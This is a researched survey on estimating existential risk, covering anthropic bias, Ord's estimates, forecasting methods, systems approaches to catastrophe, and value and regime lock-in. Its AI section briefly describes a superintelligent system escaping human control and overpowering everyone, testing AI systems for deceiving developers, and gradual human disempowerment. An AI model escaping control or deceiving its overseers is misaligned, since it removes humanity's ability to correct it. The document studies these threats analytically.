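The last factor is the chance that life survived all k eruptions. It doesn't contain p, so it lowers the likelihood of every value of p by the same proportion. The remaining factors give the formula for tossing a coin of unknown bias, so the best-fitting value of p is k/n, the observed frequency.

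Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety and would still exist if life there had ended. Nobody would tell her to correct her estimates for the fact that life survived. A person on Earth who knows the same facts about the Earth's history differs from her only in knowing "I am the human" instead of "I am the Martian", and Thomas can't see how that would reveal anything about volcanoes.

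The most disputable part of Thomas's argument is his claim that Jill should treat eruptions like coin tosses. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, and some philosophers think the size of the population affects how a person should reason from their own existence. Thomas replies that we shouldn't have to settle that question before we can reason about chance in the ordinary way, but he expects this to be controversial.

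The dispute makes little difference to the natural limit. Thomas would keep it at 1 in 87,000, and the correction for a random step would move it to 1 in 53,000 at most. The dispute matters more for physical disasters that might destroy whole regions of space. Max Tegmark and Bostrom argued in 2005 that the four billion years of life on Earth might not be evidence that such disasters are rare. If Thomas is right, that long history is a very good reason to think they are.

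### One person's judgement

Engineered viruses and advanced AI have no equivalent of the fossil record, so researchers rely on judgement. The most quoted figures are Ord's estimates, in *The Precipice* (2020), of the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He uses "unaligned" AI to mean systems whose aims conflict with those of humanity. The right-hand column shows which way he thought each risk had moved by February 2024, when he reviewed them in a talk.

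| Danger | Ord's estimate in 2020 | Direction by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | About 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Climate change | About 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| All existential risks | 1 in 6 | No new figure |

The four dangers account for about 13 of the nearly 17 percentage points in the total, and other risks make up the rest. Ord asked readers not to treat the numbers as objective or precise and said they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. They also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. He thinks the total risk would be about twice as high without those efforts.

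Ord explains the revisions in his talk *The Precipice Revisited*. Climate risk fell for two reasons. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range of scenarios, well below the worst one, on which many of the most alarming predictions depended. Climate scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The likely range had been 1.5 to 4.5 °C for about 40 years and was now 2.5 to 4 °C. Ord attributes the first change to people's actions and says the second showed that the risk had always been smaller than scientists feared.

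Nuclear risk rose after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in February 2026, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn from the field. Ord did not give a higher estimate of nuclear risk in 2020 because he knew of no scientifically established way for a war with the arsenals of the time to cause extinction, though that reason would be weaker if arsenals grew.

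On pandemics, he weighed the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines, which were ready within a year when most experts had expected at least two, against weak spending on future defences and continued research that makes pathogens more dangerous. On AI, he welcomed governments' new interest but worried about competition between the largest technology companies. He also thought it a big change that the leading systems were language models rather than agents that pursue goals. That description is now out of date because companies have built many agents from language models, as he expected they could.

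Ord gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed that much. A podcast page from The Generalist still gives his overall figure as roughly one in six. The rounding avoids false precision, but it also means a risk could double without changing the published estimate.

Beard and colleagues want individual estimates to be more systematic. A researcher could divide extinction into separate threats and give a probability for each, or list each piece of evidence and say how much it changes the estimate. Others could then challenge one step without rejecting the whole estimate. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are. The review found that few people who had published estimates reported such training, and that nobody had used these more careful procedures well.

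### Asking more people

If each person's guess contains a little truth and a lot of random error, combining many guesses should cancel some of the error. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal survey at FHI's July 2008 conference in Oxford, which asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution because of biases in how people think about such events.

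Recruiting respondents at a conference on global catastrophes creates a further problem. Attendees probably worry about catastrophes more than other experts do, and they may have spent days listening to the same talks before filling in the form. Averaging removes errors only if people make them independently. If respondents share a bias, a larger survey makes the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

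Combining answers can also produce a figure that hardly anyone believes. Suppose that three experts estimate the chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, and the chance that it would then cause extinction:

| Expert | AI is built | Extinction if it is built | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 6% |

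Multiplying the two medians gives a 25% chance of extinction, but the median of the experts' own conclusions is 6%. Asking about the steps separately can therefore produce a much higher estimate, or in other cases a lower one, than asking about the outcome.

One remedy is to give more weight to people who have been right before. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked more than 2,000 people to predict world events and found that some of them, whom it called *superforecasters*, consistently did better than the rest and outperformed intelligence professionals. An hour of training in probability noticeably improved other people's forecasts. But the superforecasters' advantage shrank when they predicted more than a year ahead, and most questions about existential risk concern periods of decades.

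Beard and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no superforecasters had yet tried to estimate the chance of human extinction, though a team had worked on nuclear war. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance of extinction and of catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity.

Skill at short-range forecasts is hard to carry over to extinction because of the way scoring works. The Good Judgment Project used the *Brier score*, which for a yes-or-no event is commonly calculated as

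(forecast − outcome)²

A forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. If humanity survives, they score 0.0001 and 0.01, so the first person looks slightly better even if the true chance was 10%. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. Forecasters normally show their skill over hundreds of questions, but this is a single question that can be settled only once.

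Prediction markets, where people trade on the probability of an event, can't reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction. The forecasting platform Metaculus had the same problem when it opened a question on extinction by 2100, so it had to ask users to answer in good faith. One proposal is to trade places in survival shelters, which would be worth having if the disaster came. Another is to bet on warning signs, such as whether terrorists will set off a nuclear weapon.

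### Getting experts to argue

Most surveys collect only a number, but structured methods also require experts to give reasons. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and arguments, and then answer again. Those with extreme views have to justify them. A newer method, the IDEA protocol, lets experts discuss their differences directly, but they submit their final estimates anonymously and need not agree.

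An unpublished study by David Manheim shows how a good interviewer can help experts think through a risk. He asked specialists in infectious disease how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people. Many disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events can cause disasters on that scale and asked for a fundamental reason why diseases could not. He then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. By the end, only one still called it impossible, and that person could now argue that public-health services would always stop the disease in time. The others reached reasonable agreement but would not let him quote them, because they thought even discussing the subject could harm their reputations.

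An interviewer who pushes experts away from estimates of zero may be correcting a failure of imagination or introducing a bias. Group discussion can also push people towards the more extreme views in the group, or lead them to agree just to avoid conflict. Beard and colleagues still think the field should use structured methods much more, particularly for AI, where most of the figures came from simple surveys.

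### What can people do with the numbers?

Rough estimates can support some comparisons. Ord's figure for AI is a hundred times his figure for nuclear war, so even if the first were five times too high and the second five times too low, AI would still be the larger risk. But his figures for AI and engineered pandemics differ only by a factor of three, which is less than the rounding and too little to justify a funder ranking one above the other. Separate estimates also can't safely be added together if the hazards make each other worse.

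The comparison between natural and human-made risks is more reliable. Ord's total of one in six over a century is about 145 times the highest natural risk allowed by the 10% limit, so even someone who thinks his total is ten times too high can accept that most of the danger now comes from human activity.

A government also can't decide what to buy from the level of risk alone. The cost-benefit arguments described earlier depend on how much a programme would lower the risk. A researcher might be sure that the chance of an engineered pandemic is 1 in 30 but have no idea whether spending a billion dollars would reduce it by a tenth or by a millionth. It may be easier to estimate the effect at one branch of a fault tree, such as how often better laboratory equipment prevents an infection.

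A list of percentages doesn't show how much confidence researchers have in each figure. Readers could judge the figures more easily if researchers reported probability and confidence separately, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. The IPCC uses one set of terms for how probable an outcome is and another for how much confidence it has in that finding, given the evidence and the level of agreement. On such a scale, extinction from natural causes this century would be very unlikely, with high confidence. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is a much higher probability, held with much lower confidence.

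Without such labels, researchers can keep citing weak estimates for years. Beard and colleagues found that existential-risk researchers often cited a 1990 estimate of how frequently supervolcanoes erupt, although many volcanologists considered it pessimistic and most other estimates were lower. They also suspect that researchers leave out their uncertainty and reasoning to protect their reputations, because a confident estimate sounds more credible and an unexplained one is harder to criticise.

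Publishing an estimate can change the risk. If a warning about laboratory accidents leads governments to tighten the rules and no pandemic follows, the original estimate may look like a false alarm even if it was correct when published.

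## Should risks be studied one hazard at a time or as connected systems?

Most estimates of catastrophe start from a list of hazards and give each its own chain of events and probability. Jehn and colleagues describe Toby Ord's *The Precipice* as one of the clearest examples of this approach, and note that other researchers find it too simplistic. The field's third wave instead favours studying both the hazards and the systems they strike, such as food supply, trade and government.

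The choice affects what people do about the risk. Someone worried about asteroids might pay for a telescope, while someone worried about food shortages might pay for grain stores, which would help after either an asteroid strike or a nuclear war.

### Asteroids as a single hazard

Asteroids suit the hazard approach well, because astronomers know roughly how often each size hits the Earth. The first two columns of the table come from *Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Mani, Erwin and Johnson, 2023), and the third follows from the first two.

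| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Chance per century | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1,000 years | 1 in 10 | Local devastation |
| 140 m | 20,000 years | 1 in 200 | Regional devastation |
| 1 km | 700,000 years | 1 in 7,000 | Possible global catastrophe |
| 5 km | 30 million years | 1 in 300,000 | Global catastrophe |
| 10 km | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million | Mass extinction |

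By 2010 astronomers had already found more than 90% of the near-Earth objects over a kilometre wide. If none of those will hit the Earth this century, the chance of an impact by an object that size falls from 1 in 7,000 to less than 1 in 70,000. Researchers in this field can rarely show so clearly how much a project has reduced a risk, or at least how much lower the risk is than people feared.

The table is less informative about what happens after the impact. A one-kilometre asteroid is only a "possible" global catastrophe because the number of deaths depends on how much dust it throws up, how much food people have stored, and whether countries share that food.

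### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Specialists in floods and earthquakes have long separated the hazard from the condition of the people it hits. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, apply this idea to existential risk:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

An earthquake is a hazard. A city is vulnerable if its buildings collapse easily, and exposed if it stands in an earthquake zone. Nobody has a unit for the vulnerability of civilisation, so the formula combining these three factors works better as a checklist than as a calculation. It is still useful because it shows that people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard.

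The "boring apocalypses" of the title are slow collapses in which no single event looks big enough to end civilisation. Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by how they arise:

- *Ontological* vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for food, air and light.
- *Passive* ones exist because nobody has acted. Humanity has no working defence against asteroids, for example, although much of the technology exists.
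- *Active* ones come from things people do carelessly. If farmers everywhere grow the same few crops, one plant disease could ruin harvests around the world.
- *Intentional* ones are there on purpose. A country that keeps its missiles ready to launch on warning accepts a greater danger of accidental war, because it thinks this will deter its enemies.

The list helps to separate vulnerabilities that policy can change, such as how governments launch missiles, from those it can't, such as people's need for sunlight. Liu and colleagues also worry that an easy technical fix for one hazard could give politicians an excuse to ignore the rest. They concede that vulnerability hardly matters for a few enormous hazards. If a physics experiment made this part of space uninhabitable, grain stores would be useless, and the only sensible policy would be to prevent the experiment.

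Later researchers often add a fourth part, *response*, because what people do after a shock can make it better or worse.

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues use the three-part scheme described earlier, which classifies a risk by the critical system it damages, how it spreads and how prevention fails. They apply the first two parts to eight scenarios, from a natural pandemic to an AI weapon, and mark which systems each could damage and how it could spread. The third part divides scenarios further. A pandemic that starts because a country failed to monitor its livestock needs a different remedy from one that starts with a laboratory leak, even if both are equally deadly.

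### What a loss of sunlight does to food

In 1815 Mount Tambora in Indonesia erupted and put about 30 million tonnes of sulphur into the atmosphere. The sulphur formed droplets that reflected sunlight, and Europe was 1 to 2 °C colder than normal the following summer. Mani and colleagues suggest that, because climate change has altered how air circulates, a similar eruption in the tropics could now cool the Earth's surface by up to 3.2 °C. That figure looks high. It equals Europe's 2 °C of cooling plus 60%, the largest increase they cite, but the world as a whole cooled less than Europe did.

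The number of people who go hungry after such an eruption depends heavily on trade. Suppose the world normally grows 100 units of grain. Exporting countries grow 60 and eat 40, while importing countries grow 40 and eat 60. A cold summer then cuts every harvest by a tenth, leaving the exporters with 54 units and the importers with 36.

| What exporters do | Exporters eat | Importers eat | Importers' share of normal |
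|---|---|---|---|
| Share the shortage equally | 36 | 54 | 90% |
| Feed their own people first and sell the rest | 40 | 50 | 83% |
| Ban exports and store the surplus | 40 | 36 | 60% |

The eruption is the same in each row, but with an export ban importers lose 40% of their food instead of 10%, while 14 units stay in storage abroad. A ban may look sensible to each government, since nobody knows how long the cold will last. But bans push up world prices, which gives other exporters a reason to impose their own. Real countries have food stocks, livestock feed they can divert to people, and different amounts of money, so the figures only show how a response can multiply the harm from a hazard.

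Volcanic eruptions, nuclear war and asteroid impacts could all block sunlight, so Avin and colleagues think that foods people could produce during years of weak sunlight may deserve more attention than they get. Someone who studied only volcanoes might reasonably conclude that such foods weren't worth the cost. A measure's cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each hazard also matter, so Avin and colleagues don't claim that a measure deserves priority merely because it helps against several hazards.

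### Smaller eruptions in the wrong places

Researchers who rank volcanoes by size worry mostly about super-eruptions. Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole argued in 2021 that much smaller eruptions could cause damage worldwide if they struck near important infrastructure. They identified "pinch points" where volcanoes are near several critical systems, such as shipping lanes and undersea cables. One is the Strait of Malacca, a narrow passage for much of Asia's trade, and another is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced computer chips.

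The *Ever Given* gave some idea of how this might work in March 2021, when it ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal for six days, holding up billions of dollars of trade. In January 2022, an eruption near Tonga cut the country's only international undersea cable for about five weeks, with little effect elsewhere because few other places depended on that cable. Both events support the claim that location matters as well as size. But anyone who calls a moderate eruption a global catastrophic risk still has to explain how disruption such as delayed shipping could lead to the deaths of 800 million people.

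Comparisons between the two approaches can also mislead. Sundaram and Mani report an argument by Michael Cassidy and Mani that Ord badly underestimated volcanic risk. Cassidy and Mani put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century at 1 in 6, compared with Ord's 1 in 10,000. But their figure is for a magnitude 7 eruption, the size of Tambora, while Ord's is for an existential catastrophe, which Tambora didn't cause. Both figures could be right if no more than about one in 1,700 eruptions of that size caused an existential catastrophe.

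The 1 in 6 chance is uncertain too. Mani and colleagues derive it from an average gap of 625 years between eruptions, but they also cite a rate of 1.16 eruptions per thousand years, which would make the chance about 1 in 9.

### *Climate Endgame*

*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and ten colleagues, is the best-known application of the systems approach to a single hazard. They argued that climate scientists had neglected the worst outcomes, and that warming could contribute to a global catastrophe through famine, extreme weather, war and disease even if the planet did not become too hot to live on. They proposed defining a global catastrophe as one that kills at least a quarter of the world's population and severely disrupts systems such as food supply within years or decades.

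Their research agenda had four parts. They wanted to know whether climate change could cause a mass extinction of species, how it could kill or sicken very large numbers of people, and how vulnerable societies are to chains of events, such as a harvest failure that leads to a financial crisis and then a war. They also proposed an "integrated catastrophe assessment" that would consider climate change alongside other global dangers. Climate scientists could not do this work alone, because whether a drought starts a war is partly a question for historians and political scientists.

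Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that researchers should not overstate catastrophic climate risks either. They pointed out that many studies already relied on extreme emissions scenarios that no longer looked plausible. Kemp and his colleagues answered that the risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Burgess and his colleagues were right that lower emissions make the hazard smaller, which is also one of the reasons Ord gave for lowering his estimate of climate risk. But a study that assumes 5 °C of warming may still leave out war and export bans, so researchers could overestimate warming and still neglect its consequences. They may also have given those consequences little attention because nobody has found a convincing route by which moderate warming could kill a quarter of humanity. The proposed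 agenda would help to find out whether one exists.

### How a connected world makes shocks bigger

In 2025 Constantin Arnscheidt and colleagues tried to bring together research on global catastrophes and research on systemic risk. CSER, where several of them worked, wanted this because, according to its *Global systemic risk*, people who study catastrophic hazards rarely draw on the systemic risk literature, and those who study systemic risk rarely consider the worst outcomes.

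The framework, which Sundaram and Mani reproduce, has four parts. Two of them, hazard and vulnerability, are familiar from Liu and colleagues. *Amplification* is the process that makes a shock's total effects much larger than its direct effects, as the export ban did in the grain example. *Latent risk* is a danger people create now that stays inactive until conditions change, such as the rapid warming that would follow if people stopped spraying particles to cool the planet.

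Arnscheidt and his colleagues think vulnerability is growing as countries trade more, rely on fewer crops and suppliers, and depend on technology that no single person understands. These changes also have benefits, such as allowing a country to import grain during a local drought that would once have caused a famine. Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam compare the situation to a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do.

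The comparison doesn't show how close the world is to that point. Global connections spread COVID-19 along airline routes, but they also let scientists in many countries share data and companies ship vaccines across borders. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) gives a death toll of between 6 and 20 million. Even 20 million is a quarter of 1% of the world's population, or a fortieth of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe.

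The framework's creators acknowledge that it has limits. Someone who describes a danger as a property of "the global system" can lose sight of the particular people who caused it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, for instance, and a handful of companies are building the most advanced AI.

### Sudden and gradual routes to an AI catastrophe

AI is hard to fit into a list of separate hazards because it can affect several of them at once. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI-enhanced surveillance, which helps police and dictators and could also make nuclear war more likely. If it revealed where a country hid its nuclear weapons, that country might fear losing them in a surprise attack and be more willing to use them first.

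The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* existential risks from AI. A decisive catastrophe happens suddenly, typically when a superintelligent system escapes human control and kills or overpowers everyone. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society over many years, until a shock it could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse. This could happen even if no single AI system were powerful enough to cause the collapse alone.

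This distinction changes what counts as safety work. Testing whether one AI system tries to deceive its developers may help prevent a decisive catastrophe, but a country whose AI systems all pass such tests could still lose its trustworthy news and secure power grid. However, almost any social problem weakens society a little. To call a collection of these problems an existential risk, a researcher has to show why the harms would add up instead of prompting people to fix them, and why the resulting collapse would be permanent.

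Jan Kulveit, who had led FHI's COVID-19 forecasting, and his co-authors describe a more specific mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator therefore has some reason to keep the population healthy and educated.

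If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at nearly all of this work, companies that keep their human staff will lose business to those that don't, and governments that refuse to use AI will fall behind their rivals. Each decision to use AI makes sense to whoever makes it, but workers lose the power to strike, and governments come to depend on taxes on AI companies instead of taxes on wages. Those companies can then press for laws that suit them, which makes it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and his co-authors think this could end with humans permanently losing almost all influence over their future, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

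One objection is that people would notice if they were gradually losing influence to AI. If AI systems do what their users want, they could warn voters and help them organise, and most countries would still have elections and property rights. Those who share Kulveit's view can answer that knowing about a problem doesn't always solve it. Every company might prefer a world with human workers and still replace its own staff because it expects competitors to do so.

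Oil-producing countries provide some evidence, because their governments can also raise money without taxing many workers. Several are harsh autocracies, as the argument predicts, but Norway is a stable democracy that saves much of its oil income for its citizens. Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, which suggests that the result depends on what a country does before the money arrives. The comparison is limited because oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

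Kulveit's argument is easier to check than a general warning about accumulated harm because it specifies the causal steps. The claim that the loss would be permanent is harder to support and depends on whether people could later regain control.

### The case for separate hazards

The hazard approach has good answers to its critics. The most practical is that systems research seldom helps anyone choose what to do first. According to Cotton‐Barratt and colleagues, Avin's scheme lists 45 critical systems. A list that long is little help to a minister who can fund only two projects.

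For a report to the United Nations' disaster-reduction office, Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts about which hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. The office had catalogued 302 hazards with the International Science Council, and the report narrowed these to ten, including volcanic gases, deadly pandemics, nuclear winter and armed conflict. It treated climate change and AI separately, as processes that can create or worsen other hazards. The list is much easier to use than a diagram of the whole world system, but it includes harmful algal blooms and leaves out asteroid impacts, which most researchers in this field would find surprising. The survey's 254 responses mostly show what disaster specialists believe, and they share the usual weakness of opinions about events that none of the respondents has seen.

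Systems explanations can also be hard to test. If a model has enough connections, someone can use it to explain almost any disaster after it happens. An estimate for a single hazard can be wrong too, but critics can usually see which number to dispute.

Hazards that damage the same system may still need different policies. A natural virus and an engineered one could both spread through airports and overwhelm hospitals, and better hospitals would help against both. But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that the best ways to reduce the two risks may differ. Monitoring farm animals could give early warning of a natural disease, while controls on laboratories or dangerous information would do more against an engineered one.

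Existential risk could also be overlooked in ordinary disaster planning. Nearly all disasters, including terrible ones, have practically no chance of killing everyone. People live all over the planet, and some have several years' worth of food or go months without outside contact. To cause extinction, a catastrophe has to reach these people too or prevent the survivors from ever recovering. A planner who prepares only for floods and power cuts may never consider how extinction could happen.

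Mani and colleagues are more hopeful that ordinary preparation would carry over to extreme events. They cite research on mass extinctions suggesting that groups of animals that had already become resilient often survived better. They also say that studies of this question conflict, and most of the fossil evidence concerns sea creatures, so this research only weakly supports any claim about hospitals or grain stores.

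Cotton-Barratt and colleagues keep the focus on extinction without treating each hazard as a simple chain. Their three stages, each with its own defence, can be written as

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(it becomes global) × P(everyone dies once it is global)

If each probability is 1 in 10, the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000, and halving any one of them halves that chance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to spend significant amounts on all three defences. They also recommend work on conditions such as bad global governance, which could weaken every defence without killing anyone directly. This method still requires probabilities for each hazard, but it can take account of what systems researchers have learned about food and trade.

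### What evidence would favour either approach?

Past disasters can help show whether the size of a hazard predicts most of the harm it does. If so, researchers can safely concentrate on hazards. But if equally large eruptions or droughts do very different amounts of damage depending on trade, wealth and government, leaving those factors out is a serious mistake. Such differences are already clear in local disasters, since an earthquake kills far more people where buildings are weak. Nobody knows whether these differences would be as large in a catastrophe that struck every country at once and left none able to send help.

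Systems researchers could make their work easier to judge by publishing predictions before a shock. For example, they could predict which countries would run short of wheat, and by how much, if a particular country banned wheat exports. Governments impose such bans often enough to test these predictions regularly. A model that repeatedly identified the right countries, and did so better than a list of the biggest importers, would deserve some trust when used to study a larger shortage.

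Experiments with emergency foods would help show whether one measure can work against several hazards. A crop that grows in the cool, dim conditions expected after an eruption might fail after a nuclear war, when people would also face radioactive fallout and ruined ports.

A sudden attempt by an AI system to seize control would support the decisive account, but it might come too late to be useful as evidence. Researchers could test the gradual account earlier. They could follow countries where AI takes over a growing share of paid work and see whether their governments begin to spend less on education and health, or become less responsive when voters want policy changed.

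## How do researchers assess lock-in?

Explaining how people might lose influence to AI is easier than showing that they could never get it back. The same problem affects every claim about *lock-in*, in which an important feature of the world becomes fixed for a very long time, or for ever. No government has lasted long enough to show whether lock-in is possible, so researchers rely on the history of dictatorships, engineering arguments about what AI could do and, more recently, simulations.

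### What becomes fixed, and for how long?

*Value lock-in* happens when everyone with power has similar aims and nobody with different aims is likely to gain power. A regime can also be locked in, if one ruler, party or constitution stays in place. So can the division of power between countries or groups. One kind of lock-in can happen without the others. For example, if one family ruled for ever but each heir had new beliefs, the regime would be locked in without fixing its values.

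Lock-in also has to last much longer than ordinary stability. A government with a 1% chance of falling each year will last about a century on average. Its chance of surviving for 1,000 years is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

A regime would have to cut its yearly risk of collapse to about 1 in 1,400 to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, and to about 1 in 1.4 million to have the same chance of lasting a million. Two or three centuries of stable government are almost no evidence that the risk is that low.

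In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord uses "lock-in" to mean that key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". This seems to leave out a dictator who could free everyone tomorrow but never will. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), regards such rulers as a central case. He prefers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman's definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). By their definition, a feature of the long-term future is locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards.

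Human extinction counts as lock-in under this definition. So does an event that settles the long-term outcome, even if much changes in the meantime. For example, the United States or China might come to dominate the world after building superintelligent AI. The winner's government could change greatly over the following centuries, but MacAskill thinks the long-term outcome might still depend on which country won.

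There is no exact point at which a reduction in uncertainty becomes large enough to count as lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues also admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought hard about its values and would still listen to new arguments. Lock-in can be good if it protects basic human rights. If the locked-in state is bad enough, it is an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom would usually class as permanent stagnation or flawed realisation.

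### Why did past dictatorships end?

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in the 2008 book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. He counts more than 100 million civilians killed by totalitarian governments in the twentieth century, in Russia, Germany, China and elsewhere. He argues that their rulers needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power and used the rest to try to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants.

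Caplan asked why these governments had not lasted longer. He wrote on the blog Econlib (2005) that if their quick end was a lucky accident, future dictators might learn from history how to rule indefinitely. He thinks their main weakness was succession. In a later post (2010), he blamed the fall of the Soviet Union on half-hearted communists such as Mikhail Gorbachev, and said that Stalin would have kept power in Gorbachev's place by murdering a few million people. Nobody can test the claim about Stalin, but the Soviet system did change enormously when its leaders changed.

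Foreign rivals make succession harder. A dictatorship that cuts itself off from the world falls behind other countries. But if it lets its future leaders learn from those countries, they may notice that people there are richer and happier, and lose faith in their own system. Rivals can also invade. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost the Second World War. Other regimes fell because their own soldiers or officials organised a coup, or stood aside while someone else did.

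Finnveden and colleagues suggest how each of these causes could disappear. Medicine might stop rulers from ageing, or an AI system might rule and never need a successor. AI soldiers would not defect if their designers had made them reliably loyal. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and its officials could not compare it with a freer country. Caplan had already argued that the main political danger was world government and the main technological danger was anything that helps with succession. According to Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, which quotes his chapter, he thought a regime might even use genetic testing to protect itself, because political views are partly inherited.

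The evidence on succession is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. This suggests that most dictators lose power in some other way first. The finding is less informative about a ruler who has already dealt with coups and invasions, because age may then be the only limit left. North Korea has now lasted longer than the Soviet Union did, and its ruling family has passed power from father to son twice while bordering a much richer and freer country.

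Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. When he repeated the figure on Econlib (2008), he acknowledged that it involved guesswork. History is good evidence of what ended particular regimes, but no regime has been free of all these threats at once, so history can't show how long one would last without them.

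### Can values outlast the people who hold them?

MacAskill is more concerned with the survival of a ruler's values than with the survival of the ruler. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that people with power often try to entrench their values by destroying the alternatives. His examples include the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them in 1209, which by MacAskill's account killed about 200,000 Cathars over 20 years. By 1350, no Cathars remained in Europe.

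The case shows that a determined authority can destroy a rival set of values, and that the loss can last for centuries, but not that the winner's own values are secure. The Catholic Church defeated the Cathars but lost much of Europe to Protestantism in the sixteenth century. MacAskill's next example is a similar reversal, which came with a new ruler, as Caplan would have expected. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I banned the Mass.

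MacAskill also chose these cases to illustrate a point. To find out how often purges work, a historian would have to count the failures too, including sects that survived persecution and grew.

MacAskill uses the example of a roulette ball to answer the objection that values have always changed eventually and will go on changing. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. The comparison shows that stability can follow a long period of change, but not that the world is close to settling, a claim MacAskill bases on future technology. Until now, people have died and have had little control over what the next generation believes. In future, most new minds may be AI systems, and their designers will choose their goals. A dictator's subjects might sincerely support the regime because someone had designed them to, so the dictator would not need to spy on them.

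The same power could be dangerous in a democracy. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances partly because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works similarly, it might stop in a society that gave all its new minds the currently approved opinions. People might also learn to alter their own minds, and a zealot could then choose to become incapable of doubt.

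### How could an institution last for a million years?

In 2021 the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in as a weak point in his case that this could be the most important century in history. He admitted in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy" and that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman finished such a report the following year.

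"AGI and Lock-in" assumes that artificial general intelligence exists, and in particular that AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, but it doesn't assume superintelligence. It argues that people could then build an institution that would pursue almost any chosen aim for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It claims only that this is technically feasible, and says little about how likely it is.

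The founders would first need to record exactly what they wanted. A written constitution is too short to cover every unforeseen situation, and later generations can't ask its writers what they meant. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead, such as a digital copy of a person's brain or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Whenever a new problem came up, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

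The stored mind must then survive without errors. Suppose each digit in a computer file has a chance p of becoming corrupted. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the result is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 3 times in a million. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100 million. Engineers also have methods that achieve such low error rates with less storage. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. A single fire could destroy every copy kept in one place, so the institution would keep them in many distant places. This step is the best supported, because computers already use such methods.

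The institution would also have to survive natural disasters. Ord's estimate of natural existential risk, 1 in 10,000 a century, would leave only about a 37% chance of survival over a million years. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution run by AI would do much better than people. It would not catch diseases, and after a large eruption or asteroid impact it would need no harvests and could run on nuclear power or stored energy. In a billion years or more, the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable, but by then the institution could have moved elsewhere.

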